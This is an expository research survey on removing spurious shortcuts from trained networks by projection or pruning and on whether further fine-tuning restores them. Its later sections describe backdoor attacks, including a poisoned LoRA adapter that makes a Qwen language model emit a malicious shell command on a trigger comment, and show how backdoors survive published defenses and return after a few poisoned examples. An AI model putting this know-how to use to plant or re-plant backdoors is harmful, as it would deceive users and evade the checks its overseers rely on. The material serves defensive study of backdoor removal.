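# How models regain a removed shortcut when they are trained further

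## Shortcuts, and how they are removed from a trained model

In machine learning, a *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. Image classifiers easily learn shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another that detected pneumonia by the markers that individual hospitals leave on their X-rays. Engineers can remove a shortcut without training a new model, either by deleting the part of the model's internal signal that carries the shortcut or by switching off the neurons that respond to it. The edited model is often trained further on data in which the shortcut still predicts the label. It then matters whether the model regains the shortcut faster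 than a model that never relied on it would learn it, and which parts of the network were free to change.

### The date-stamp example

A classifier might be trained to sort photographs of skin lesions into melanoma and benign. Most of its melanoma photographs came from a clinic whose camera prints the date in the corner, and most of the benign ones came from elsewhere. The date stamp is the *artifact*, the part of the input that serves as the shortcut. Training data in which the artifact usually appears with one label are *biased data*. The few photographs that break the pattern, such as a benign mole with a stamp or a melanoma without one, are *conflicting examples*, because the stamp or its absence points to the wrong label.

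The example resembles an experiment that Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe in *Navigating Neural Space*. They used ISIC2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images, and trained several standard networks on the result. One of them, a ResNet-18, classified 84% of clean test images correctly, but 54% when every test image had a timestamp.

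*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives several reasons why a network relies on the date stamp when it could use the lesion. Ordinary training rewards low average error, however the model achieves it. When two features both predict the label, training tends to favour the one that is simpler to learn or less noisy. A date stamp is nearly the same patch of pixels every time, while melanomas vary a great deal. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing mostly near water, from those created by how the data were collected. The date stamp's correlation with the label is of the second kind, and it will persist for as long as people collect photographs in the same way.

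Average accuracy hides the problem. Suppose the classifier receives 1,000 test photographs, with these invented results:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, stamp | 190 | 186 | 98% |
| Melanoma, no stamp | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Benign, stamp | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Benign, no stamp | 780 | 772 | 99% |

The classifier gets 968 of the 1,000 photographs right (about 97%), because relying on the stamp gives the correct answer in 970 of them. Its reliance on the stamp shows in its *worst-group accuracy*, which is 30% in the table. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) defines a group as a combination of label and artifact, and worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy over all groups. This measure is less precise when groups are small, and the groups that matter most are usually the smallest. The table has only 20 stamped benign photographs, so one image changes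 that group's accuracy by five points. Delzer and Bender found that having so few examples made validation data unreliable for choosing between models or settings.

### Encoding and reliance

A network can encode the date stamp without relying on it. It *encodes* the artifact if the artifact can be read from its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. It *relies* on the artifact if its output changes when the artifact changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés, which may encode the applicant's gender without basing its decision on it.

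Researchers usually detect encoding with a *linear probe*. They freeze the network, record the activations $h$ of one layer for many photographs, and train a linear classifier, $w \cdot h + b$, to predict from them whether a stamp is present. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the layer encodes the stamp. Detecting reliance requires an intervention, in which researchers add a stamp to a clean photograph, or remove one, and check whether the prediction changes. The drop from 84% to 54% in the timestamp experiment measures reliance.

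Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show that a network can encode a shortcut without carrying it through to its prediction. They pasted the image of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained a separate network at each of ten rates. For each layer, they estimated how much of the variation in the activations the lens accounted for, after controlling for the other concepts and the diagnosis. Even in the clean network, which was trained without the lens, the early layers encoded it because the test images contained it. The clean network filtered it out from the fourth layer before the output onwards, whereas a network trained with the lens on 40% of its melanoma images carried it through to the prediction.

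Linear probes gave misleading results on the same clean network. Rane and colleagues tested it on sets of images in which lenses and melanomas were increasingly correlated, up to a correlation of 0.94. The importance that the probe assigned to the lens in the last layers rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total over all concepts, although the network could not have learned to use the lens. Their own measure stayed below 1%. The probe's figure probably rose because, when lenses and melanomas nearly always appear together, a probe can detect lenses by detecting melanomas. Even to show that a network encodes an artifact, a probe therefore needs many images in which the artifact and the label vary independently.

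### Removal by projection

To remove the stamp by *projection*, an engineer first splits the network at some layer. The layers up to that point, the *backbone*, turn the photograph into a vector of activations $h$. The remaining layer or layers, the *head*, turn $h$ into a prediction. The best-known procedure is Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC, which Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.)

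The procedure begins with two sets of melanoma photographs, one with stamps and one without. Both sets come from the same class so that the difference between them reflects the stamp and not the disease. The engineer averages the activations in each set and subtracts:

$$a \propto \text{mean}(h \mid \text{stamp}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no stamp})$$

Scaled to length 1, $a$ is the artifact direction. For neural networks, Anders and colleagues instead took $a$ from the weights of a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Pahde and colleagues argue for the difference of means, because a classifier's weights also adjust to unrelated variation that helps separate the sets. They compared the two in a related method that fine-tunes the model with a penalty on sensitivity along $a$. The difference of means raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on stamped images from 54% to 73%, while the weights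 of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, raised it only to 59%. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with the difference of means, and only to 82% with the support vector machine.

Next comes a reference point $z$, the mean activation of the photographs without a stamp. The engineer then inserts one fixed operation between backbone and head:

$$h' = h - a\,\big(a \cdot (h - z)\big)$$

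This replaces the component of $h$ along $a$ with its typical value for unstamped photographs, $z$. For example, with two neurons, suppose $a = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a stamped photograph gives $h = (5, 5)$, whose component along $a$ is 7. If the average for unstamped photographs is $z = 2$, the operation subtracts $5a = (3, 4)$ and leaves $h' = (2, 1)$, whose component along $a$ is 2. Components at right angles to $a$ don't change. Setting the component to $z$ leaves unstamped photographs almost unchanged, because their component is already near 2. Setting it to zero would shift their activations too, and the head might misclassify activations unlike any it was trained on.

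If the head is a single linear layer with weights $w$, for example, applying $w$ to the projected activations gives the same result, up to a constant, as applying $w' = w - (w \cdot a)\,a$ to the original ones. Since $w'$ has no component along $a$, variation in that direction cannot affect the output. But P-ClArC doesn't change the trained weights, so the backbone still computes the stamp signal and the head still has its old weight along $a$.

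P-ClArC assumes that everything else the model needs lies at right angles to the artifact direction. If the representation mixes the stamp with, for instance, the dark pigment of a lesion, the projection removes some of both from the representation of every photograph, stamped or not. In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), which compares correction methods on ISIC images, P-ClArC did not stop a VGG-16, an older type of image network, from relying on an artificially inserted artifact.

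Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) instead adds the artifact's signal to the activations of photographs from every class, so that the stamp no longer distinguishes the classes. The layers after the addition must then be trained further, because at first the head tends to classify every altered photograph as melanoma.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a stricter method, a closed-form formula that removes all linearly readable information about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Its proof uses the fact that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept. Projecting out the full difference of means is therefore enough to defeat linear probes on the images used to compute those means. These guarantees cover only linear classifiers. Fel and colleagues found that both plain projection and LEACE can leave traces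 in the covariance of the activations, from which a quadratic classifier recovers the concept.

### Removal by pruning units

*Unit pruning* switches off individual neurons, or whole channels in a convolutional network, by setting their weights or activations to zero. Using stamped and unstamped copies of the same photographs, the engineer measures how much each unit's activation rises when the stamp appears. The engineer then switches off the units with the largest rises, checking along the way that accuracy on clean images holds up. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a case in which the researchers zeroed, one after another, the 20 most relevant filters that responded to a watermark. The filters had helped the network recognise safes, but it could still do so from other features.

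Often nobody has recorded which images carry the artifact, so the ranking has to come from the model's own errors. Zheng and colleagues compare, within one class, a unit's median activation on misclassified and on correctly classified images. In the running example, 14 of the 22 benign photographs that the model gets wrong carry a stamp, against 6 of the 778 that it gets right. A unit that responds to stamps is therefore more active on the errors, and the method zeroes it and retrains the last layer. In *BiasPruner*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) first train a network with a loss that favours easy examples, so that it quickly learns any shortcut in the data. They then score each unit by how much more strongly it responds to images the network classifies correctly and confidently than to images it gets wrong. In tests on skin lesions and chest X-rays, they pruned the 60% of units with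 the highest scores and trained the rest for 20 more epochs (passes through the data), with extra weight on the hard images.

A third method, from *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022), ranks units by their influence on the gap in the classifier's results between groups of patients. It prunes the network in steps and returns the least biased version that still meets a set level of performance.

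Pruning works best when a few units carry the artifact and little else. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tested several artifacts on handwritten digits. A small patch in a fixed place was the easiest to prune away, while using the method against blur or a colour shift lowered accuracy. A date stamp is therefore a favourable case. The result also depends on the network. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that a linear classifier on a ResNet-50 did better on its worst group when it used only the 50 neurons that responded least to the background. DINOv2, a more recent image model, had no distinctive background neurons to discard. An artifact spread thinly over many units can still have a clear direction, which is the reason to use projection instead. Pruning one unit is itself a projection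 in which $a$ points along that unit's axis and the reference value is zero.

### Why a corrected model goes back into training

*Further fine-tuning* means any training after the removal, and it is sometimes part of the correction. Delzer and Bender explain that P-ClArC needs no further fine-tuning in the simplest setting, where the artifact occurs in only one class, but may need some when the biased data have shaped the decision boundary differently. *Reveal to Revise* fine-tuned the last dense layers for ten epochs with every method it compared.

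Other reasons to train a model further arise later. Bayasi and colleagues point out that medical data keep changing as clinics buy new devices, revise their imaging protocols and need the model to recognise new diseases. The skin-lesion classifier might be adapted for a second hospital, given a third class for another type of skin cancer, or updated each year with the latest photographs.

The new photographs will usually carry the old bias. If the melanoma clinic still uses the camera that prints the date, each year's collection repeats the correlation. Ordinary checks are unlikely to catch it because, as Delzer and Bender note, the validation data tend to come from the same source and contain the same correlation. Labelling the artifact by hand is often infeasible, and the automated tool they tested struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. Anders and colleagues warn that discarding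 every stamped image also discards valid features, and in the running example it would remove most of the melanoma images.

Delzer and Bender firmly advise anyone who trains a projected model further to update only the layers after the projection and keep the earlier ones frozen. The direction $a$ is fixed when the model is corrected, so if the backbone keeps learning, it may come to represent the stamp along another direction, which the projection does not remove (*re-encoding*). A-ClArC also trains only the layers after the point of intervention. The advice is easy to follow when the update adds a disease class, since that mainly requires a new output in the head. It is harder to follow when the update adapts the model to a new camera, because the camera can change colour and sharpness in ways the frozen layers were not trained on, and adapting to it may require changing those layers.

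## Planted triggers return after a few poisoned examples

Date stamps are a poor way to test whether a corrected model regains a shortcut unusually fast, because researchers often have no record of the stamps and seldom have a model trained on the same photographs without the bias. Security researchers study a kind of shortcut that avoids both difficulties. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker plants a shortcut by adding a small pattern, the *trigger*, to some of the training images and changing their labels to one chosen class. The trained network still classifies ordinary images correctly, but it assigns almost any image with the trigger to the attacker's class.

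Researchers who plant a trigger know exactly what it is and can add it to any test image. They measure the model's reliance on it by the *attack success rate*, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. They can also train an identical network on the same images without the trigger. This *control model* never relied on the shortcut, and it receives the same further fine-tuning as the corrected model.

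### The retuning experiment

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran the experiment that later studies have repeated. They trained three standard image networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes, they started from a ResNet-18 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In most runs they poisoned 5% of the training images.

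The experiment used four triggers, each planted in a separate network. The first was a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard in the lower right corner, the second was faint noise blended over the whole image, and the third was an invisible pattern that differed from image to image. The attacker added the fourth only to images that already belonged to the target class, so their labels stayed correct.

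Min and colleagues then tried to remove the triggers with five published methods, all of which need only a small set of clean images. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are abnormally sensitive to small disturbances and switches them off. The same team had introduced another of the five, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), a year earlier. As Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, describe it, FST gives the head new random weights $w$ and trains the whole network on clean images with an added penalty:

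$$\text{classification loss} + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{orig}}\rangle, \qquad \|w\| = \|w^{\text{orig}}\|$$

The inner product is large when the new head resembles the old one, so penalizing it pushes the two heads apart, and the backbone must change its features to suit the new head. Fixing the length of $w$ stops training from lowering the penalty by making the weights huge. The other three methods were I-BAU and FT-SAM, which are also forms of fine-tuning, and BTI-DBF, which first reconstructs the trigger and then trains against the reconstruction.

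All five methods worked by the usual standard. In the ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, each cut the attack success rate from 96% or higher to below 6% for every trigger. Min and colleagues then trained the corrected networks for five more epochs on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, almost all of them clean. The poisoned images numbered five for the checkerboard, one for the noise, ten for the invisible pattern and two for the trigger with true labels, under 1% of the 2,500 in the original training set. The table gives the attack success rates afterwards.

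| Network before retuning | Checkerboard | Noise | Invisible pattern | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (control) | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

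Across all their settings, Min and colleagues report an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, which had been the two best methods before retuning. The checkerboard trigger also returned on the larger datasets, reaching 93% or more after FST, while the clean network stayed under 1%. However, with only 1% of the training images poisoned, the noise trigger did not come back after ANP (0.8%, against 2.8% for the clean network). In the DenseNet-161, the trigger with true labels reached only 12% after FT-SAM. Recovery therefore depends on the trigger, the network and the method, although full or nearly full recovery was by far the most common result.

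### Why the control model matters

The network corrected with ANP reached 100% on the checkerboard after training on five new poisoned images. A clean network trained on the same images for the same number of epochs ended at 0.2%, so five images were too few to teach the trigger from nothing. The corrected network must have kept something from its first training.

This reasoning holds only when there are few poisoned examples. Min and colleagues warn that ten checkerboard images would significantly raise the clean network's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 too, and the comparison is useless once both networks approach 100%. Their result is a difference in how fast the two networks learn the trigger, measured with a number of poisoned images chosen to reveal that difference.

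Unlike the corrected networks, the clean network never went through a removal. Pruning a network or tuning it on a small set of images might itself make it easier to change, and Min and colleagues did not apply the same methods to the clean network to rule this out. *Exact purification*, the second row of the table, partly addresses this concern. It assumes that the defender knows the real trigger. The researchers added the trigger to 10% of the clean tuning images, kept the true labels, and fine-tuned the backdoored network for 20 epochs. The resulting network resisted retuning about as well as the clean one, even though it had gone through a removal.

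In the skin-lesion example, the equivalent of exact purification would be to fine-tune on benign moles with date stamps, labelled benign. These conflicting examples teach the network that the stamp carries no information. Exact purification may therefore teach the network to ignore the checkerboard without removing it from the network's representation. The attack success rate cannot show whether this has happened, because it measures only whether the network relies on the checkerboard.

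### The path back to the backdoored model

To explain why exact purification held and the other methods did not, Min and colleagues compared the networks' weights. They drew a straight line from the backdoored network to a corrected one and tested the networks along it:

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{corrected}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At $t = 0$ this is the backdoored network, at $t = 1$ the corrected one, and at $t = 0.5$ every weight is the average of the two. Researchers call two networks *linearly mode-connected* if the error stays low all the way along such a line. On each line between the backdoored network and a corrected one, the error on images with the trigger rose steeply at some point, so the backdoored and corrected networks lie in separate basins, regions of weight space where the loss is low. Lines between exact purification and the other corrected networks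 had no such rise, so all the corrected networks share a basin.

Networks corrected by ordinary removal lie closer to the edge of the backdoored region than networks corrected by exact purification. When an ordinary corrected network was mixed with the backdoored one, the attack success rate passed 20% at about the halfway point. After exact purification, the rate was still at or below 2% there, and the error on trigger images remained high until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. On this account, ordinary removal stops as soon as the attack success rate is low, which happens just past the edge, so a few gradient steps on poisoned images are enough to push the weights back over. After exact purification the edge is further away, and the same few steps do not reach it.

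There was almost no barrier for clean images anywhere on these lines. A network can therefore return to the backdoored basin without losing accuracy on clean images, and someone who monitors only clean accuracy during further fine-tuning would not notice.

This explanation is incomplete because $t$ measures a share of the line, and the lines differ in length. A network at the end of a long line may be far from the edge in absolute distance even if the edge lies halfway along. Path-Aware Minimization supports the explanation more directly. Min and colleagues designed this removal method to push the network further along the line, and it kept all four triggers below 9% after retuning in the setting of the table.

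### A language model, and the limits of distance

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, repeated the test on language models and separated the size of a weight change from its direction. They planted their backdoors in *LoRA adapters*. An adapter keeps a model's original weights frozen and adds a small correction $\Delta W = \beta BA$ to each layer, where $B$ and $A$ are thin, trainable matrices. People share adapters publicly, so a user may download a poisoned one. Fu and Gao trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 1,000 harmless technical instructions and 50 that ended in a particular code comment. This comment was the trigger that made the model answer with a malicious shell command.

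To remove the trigger, Fu and Gao computed how it changed the adapter's output in each module of the network, took the main direction of that change and projected it out of $B$. This resembles P-ClArC, but it edits weights instead of activations. The attack success rate fell to 0%. They then merged the corrected adapter into the model, froze the merged weights and trained a new adapter on five poisoned examples.

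| Model before retuning | Loss, first epoch | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, one direction projected out | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Clean base model | 2.27 | 0% | 100% |
| Corrected, six rounds of projection | 1.98 | 0% | 100% |
| Base model with a harmless adapter | 3.02 | 0% | 42% |

The clean base model learned the trigger fully in two epochs, so the corrected model's head start lasted one epoch. The corrected model's first-epoch loss, which measures how badly it predicts the poisoned answers, was less than a fifth of the clean model's. After other published removal methods, including pruning, the trigger's success rate returned to between 92% and 100% in the first epoch. Most of these figures come from only 12 test prompts, so one prompt changes the rate by about eight points. A clean model can also learn some of the trigger in the first epoch. When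 Fu and Gao used a backdoor that produces Chinese phishing text, the clean model reached 25%, against 100% for the corrected one.

Distance alone explains little about how quickly the trigger returns. Fu and Gao added random noise to the poisoned adapter until its weight change was more than twice as large, and the trigger still came back fully in one epoch. When they instead scrambled the adapter's matrix $B$, which kept the size of the change but destroyed its alignment with the trigger, the trigger returned no faster than in the clean model. The trigger returned faster when more of its effect on the adapter's output was left. With 58% left, it returned completely in one epoch; with 23%, it returned in 42% of cases; and with 12%, it did not return. This is compatible with Min and colleagues' account if their line is read as the particular direction that undoes the backdoor.

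Getting down to 12% took six rounds of projection at both ends of the adapter and cut the size of $B$ by two thirds. The removal was thorough because it took away most of what the adapter had added, and the model then learned the trigger about as fast as the clean base model. A single-pass version also kept the trigger from returning in the first epoch on the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, but on InternLM2.5-1.8B the trigger was back to 100% after one epoch.

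The harmless adapter in the last row resisted for longer than the clean model. Fu and Gao had trained it on 1,000 benign examples, which taught it answers that conflict with the malicious ones. When they randomly rotated its output directions while keeping the size of the change identical, the extra resistance disappeared and the rate after two epochs rose from 42% to 100%. Removing the trigger can at best make a model relearn it as slowly as the clean model learns it. Slowing relearning further requires training the model on something that opposes the shortcut, and such training may also have helped exact purification.

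### A rerun with harder triggers

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the retuning test on CIFAR-10 with ten kinds of trigger. After retuning, the attack success rate averaged 51% for ANP, 68% for BTI-DBF, 45% for Path-Aware Minimization and 12% for their own new method. The general finding held, but the rates were lower than in 2024, sometimes far lower. With ANP and the patch trigger, the rate after retuning was 3.6%, where Min and colleagues had found 100%.

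A likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues pruned more heavily than Min and colleagues, removing more of the backdoor along with more of the useful network. At the same poisoning rate of 10%, ANP lowered clean accuracy by nearly four points in Zhu and colleagues' network and by about 0.4 points in Min and colleagues' network. If so, comparisons of how durable removal methods are should hold clean accuracy constant, or a method can look durable only because its users accepted more damage to the model.

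The rerun also found a weakness in exact purification. It averaged 10% over the ten triggers, but after retuning with just two poisoned images it reached 71% on Refool, a trigger that looks like a reflection in the picture. Zhu and colleagues say that clean models resisted the same attack, but they give no clean-model figure for Refool. They say such triggers are difficult because training on them changes many of the weights that the ordinary task also uses, so a removal that spares the ordinary task also spares part of the trigger. Some of these triggers survived the removal itself, including Narcissus, which ANP left at 98% before any retuning. Part of ANP's 51% average therefore comes from a backdoor it never removed.

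A third replication, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), re-poisoned corrected versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with between 10 and 500 examples. After pruning, as few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate, whereas projecting the hijacked directions out of the weights slowed the return considerably. The researchers conclude that projection forces an attacker to rebuild the shortcut from scratch. But their comparison includes only an uncorrected model and the three defences, with no clean LLaVA to show how fast a model learns the shortcut from scratch.

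### How far a planted patch resembles a date stamp

A checkerboard in the corner of an image looks similar to a date stamp, but the two relate to the label differently. An ordinary poisoned image might show a truck with a checkerboard and the label "airplane". Nothing else in the picture supports that label, so a network can fit the example only by using the trigger. A date-stamped image of a melanoma is correctly labeled, so a corrected classifier that already uses the lesion can fit it without the stamp, and the loss then pushes it much less toward using the stamp again. In this respect, the retuning test probably exaggerates how quickly a natural shortcut returns from a given number of images.

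The difference in the number of images has the opposite effect. Min and colleagues included at most ten poisoned images in about a thousand on CIFAR-10 and at most 35 on the larger datasets, whereas most of the melanomas in every update of the skin-lesion classifier would carry a stamp. The trigger with true labels is closest to the natural case, and two images were enough to bring it back to 90% or more after each of the five published removal methods in the table. This evidence is still indirect, because such attacks normally also distort the images to make the object harder to recognise and the trigger more useful.

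Natural shortcuts also tend to overlap more with the real features, as the background of a photograph does with its subject. Min and colleagues found in 2023 that the overlap depends partly on how common the trigger is. When they poisoned 10% of the images, the images with the trigger formed a separate cluster in the backbone's output, and retraining only the head brought the attack success rate below 5%. When they poisoned 1%, the images with the trigger mixed with clean images of the target class, and the success rate for the checkerboard trigger stayed at 100% after they retrained the head. It fell to 3% when they gave the head new random weights, froze it and trained only the backbone. The choice of which layers to train therefore affects removing a shortcut as well as regaining it, and retraining only the head can fail to remove the shortcut in the first place.

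Wording can be a more natural trigger than a patch. Fu and Gao also used ordinary business phrases and a double-negation sentence style as triggers. Projecting out one direction completely suppressed the phrases, but the sentence style still worked in 54% of cases. Five poisoned examples restored both to 100% in one epoch.

The clean control is the hardest part to carry over to shortcuts such as date stamps. Nothing links a checkerboard to a class before poisoning, so researchers can obtain a clean network by leaving the checkerboard out of the training data. A date stamp consists of digits, which probably appear many times in the everyday photographs used for pretraining. A network pretrained on those photographs may be able to detect stamps even if it has never relied on them to diagnose melanoma, so it could learn the shortcut quickly without an earlier biased training run.

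## How training rebuilds a shortcut around a projection

For most of the corrected networks in the retuning experiments, the correction had changed the weights. A P-ClArC projection does not change the weights and stays in place during further fine-tuning, so a shortcut can return only by reaching the head through another path. Fel and colleagues worked out how gradient descent builds such a path, first in a linear model small enough to solve by hand and then in deeper networks.

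### A two-layer model

The input $x$ has two parts. The vector $x_c$ holds the real features, such as the colour and outline of a lesion, and the single number $x_s$ is the shortcut, such as the presence of a date stamp. The backbone is a matrix $W$ that produces activations $h = Wx$. A projection $P = I - aa^\top$ deletes the component of $h$ along the artifact direction $a$, and a linear head $w$ reads what is left:

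$$\hat{y} = w \cdot (P\,W x)$$

The model first trains without the projection until it relies on the shortcut, which by then has a direction in the activations separate from those of the real features. Fel and colleagues then insert the projection $P$ and continue training. The activations are centred, so the reference value that P-ClArC would restore is zero.

Let $\delta$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. With squared loss, $\tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2$, this is simply the error, $\hat y - y$. Because $P$ is symmetric, the prediction can also be written $\hat y = (Pw)\cdot(Wx)$, and the chain rule then gives the direction in which gradient descent moves the two sets of weights:

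$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,P\,W\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x], \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -\,(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]^\top$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data, and $t$ is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

Both updates are orthogonal to $a$ because $P$ removes anything along $a$, so the components of $w$ and $W$ along $a$ never change. The backbone still encodes the date stamp along $a$, the head still has its old weight there, and the model would use the stamp again if someone removed the projection.

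The new encoding appears in the column of $W$ that multiplies the shortcut, called $W_s$:

$$\frac{dW_s}{dt} = -\,(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x_s]$$

The stamp therefore reappears along $Pw$, the part of the head that survived the projection. The head already uses this direction to detect the lesion, so once the backbone encodes the stamp there, the head responds to it without having to change.

The speed at which training rebuilds the shortcut depends on $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_s]$, which measures how far the model's remaining errors line up with the shortcut. This is zero before the projection, because a fully trained model has no error left that the shortcut could reduce. The projection makes it nonzero by removing the shortcut's contribution, which leaves the predictions for stamped melanomas too low. Writing the stamp back into the activations then lowers the loss.

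If the real features already explain the labels, the best predictor gives the shortcut no weight, so removing it doesn't increase the loss and training doesn't push the backbone to rebuild it. With the logistic loss that classifiers normally use, the error on a melanoma is one minus the probability that the model assigns to melanoma. A stamped melanoma has an error of 0.01 if that probability is 99%, and 0.4 if it is 60%. A truck with a planted checkerboard trigger and the label "airplane" has an error of almost 1. A date stamp should therefore return mainly through melanomas that the corrected classifier handles badly.

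### How fast the shortcut returns

Suppose the shortcut has variance 1 and is independent of the real features, the model fits the real features exactly, and the head stays fixed. Write $\beta$ for the weight that the best linear predictor gives the shortcut, and $c = w \cdot P W_s$ for the weight that the model currently gives it. The error then lines up with the shortcut by $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_s] = c - \beta$. Multiplying the equation for $W_s$ by $Pw$ gives

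$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \|Pw\|^2(\beta - c), \qquad c(t) = \beta\left(1 - e^{-\|Pw\|^2 t}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, $\|Pw\| = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the projection sets $c$ to 0 and raises the loss by $\tfrac12\beta^2 = 0.125$. The first training step raises $c$ to 0.005. Half of the lost weight returns by $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, or about 69 steps, and 90% returns after about 230 steps.

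Fel and colleagues' general solution for a fixed head reduces to the same expression when the correlation between the shortcut and the real features is zero. Their initial speed, $\|Pw\|^2\beta$, also matches. When the head trains too, the shortcut initially returns at this speed, and the head can then put extra weight on the new encoding.

The formula doesn't include the old encoding, so a control model that had never relied on the stamp, but whose head read the lesion equally strongly, would follow the same curve. Under this formula, an exact projection gives the corrected model no head start, and one can come only from leakage, when the chosen direction misses part of the shortcut. Most of the corrected networks in the retuning experiments did have a head start. Fel and colleagues tested the effect of leakage by tilting $a$ away from the true direction, which changed where the regrowth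 began but had little effect on its speed. Similarly, in Fu and Gao's language models, the trigger returned sooner when more of its effect had survived the removal.

Real shortcuts overlap with the real features, and the overlap changes the timing. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the shortcut and some combination of the real features. After the projection, the model can recover part of its lost accuracy by leaning harder on that combination, as well as by rebuilding the shortcut. With a fixed head, the fraction of the original reliance that has returned by time $t$ is

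$$\frac{c(t)}{\beta} = 1 - \tfrac12\left(e^{-\mu(1+\rho)t} + e^{-\mu(1-\rho)t}\right), \qquad \mu = \|Pw\|^2$$

For $\rho = 0.95$, one of the two terms decays 39 times more slowly than the other, so about half of the reliance returns quickly and the other half returns slowly. With the numbers above, the model takes about 3,200 steps to reach 90%, compared with 230 for an independent shortcut.

Stopping training between the two phases therefore preserves some of the correction with little remaining increase in loss. At the best stopping point for $\rho = 0.95$, after roughly 190 steps, the model has regained 53% of its old reliance on the shortcut and reversed 98% of the increase in loss caused by the projection. By then, it would have regained 86% of its reliance on an independent shortcut. If training continues to convergence, the reliance returns in full at any correlation below 1. Fel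 and colleagues conclude that a projection suits a short fine-tuning run better than long pretraining.

### Networks with many layers

Most modern networks are *residual*, which means that each block adds its output to a running sum instead of replacing it. If $r_i$ is the sum after block $i$, then $r_i = r_{i-1} + f_i(r_{i-1};\theta_i)$, where $\theta_i$ are the block's weights. Suppose the projection comes after block $j$ and everything above it computes $\hat y = F(P r_j)$. For every block at or below the cut,

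$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\, J_i^\top R_i^\top P\,\nabla F\big], \qquad i \le j$$

Here $R_i$ holds the derivatives of $r_j$ with respect to $r_i$, and $J_i$ holds those of block $i$'s output with respect to its weights. Reading from the right, $P\,\nabla F$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, with the artifact direction removed. It corresponds to $Pw$ in the two-layer model. The next factor carries this gradient back from the cut to block $i$, and the one after it converts the gradient into a change in that block's weights.

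Because each block adds to the sum, $R_i$ always contains the identity matrix, so part of the signal arrives unchanged at every block below the cut. The signal pushes any linear map in those blocks whose inputs contain the shortcut to write it along the direction that the upper layers read.

The protection is weaker here than in the two-layer model. Only the output weights of the last block before the cut keep a frozen component along $a$, and all earlier blocks can change freely. The blocks after the cut add their outputs to the same running sum, so once the shortcut gets past the projection, they can write it along $a$ again. To keep that direction empty, an engineer would have to project after every later block as well.

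A real corrected network might get a head start in relearning the shortcut from its lower blocks, which can already detect it. The two-layer model receives the shortcut as an input, so it never has to learn to detect it. A skin-lesion classifier receives pixels, so its lower blocks must compute the stamp signal before any later block can pass it on. The projection leaves those blocks unchanged, so a corrected classifier only has to redirect their output, while a control model without a stamp detector would have to build one first. Fel and colleagues did not train such a control, so this remains an inference from their equations.

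### Removal holds when the backbone is frozen

In the two-layer model, the shortcut cannot return if the backbone is frozen and the projection has removed all of $W_s$, because the shortcut's weight $w \cdot PW_s$ stays zero however the head is trained. This supports Delzer and Bender's advice to train only the layers after the projection. The guarantee is weaker for heads with several layers, because a nonlinear head might use traces of the shortcut that the projection leaves behind.

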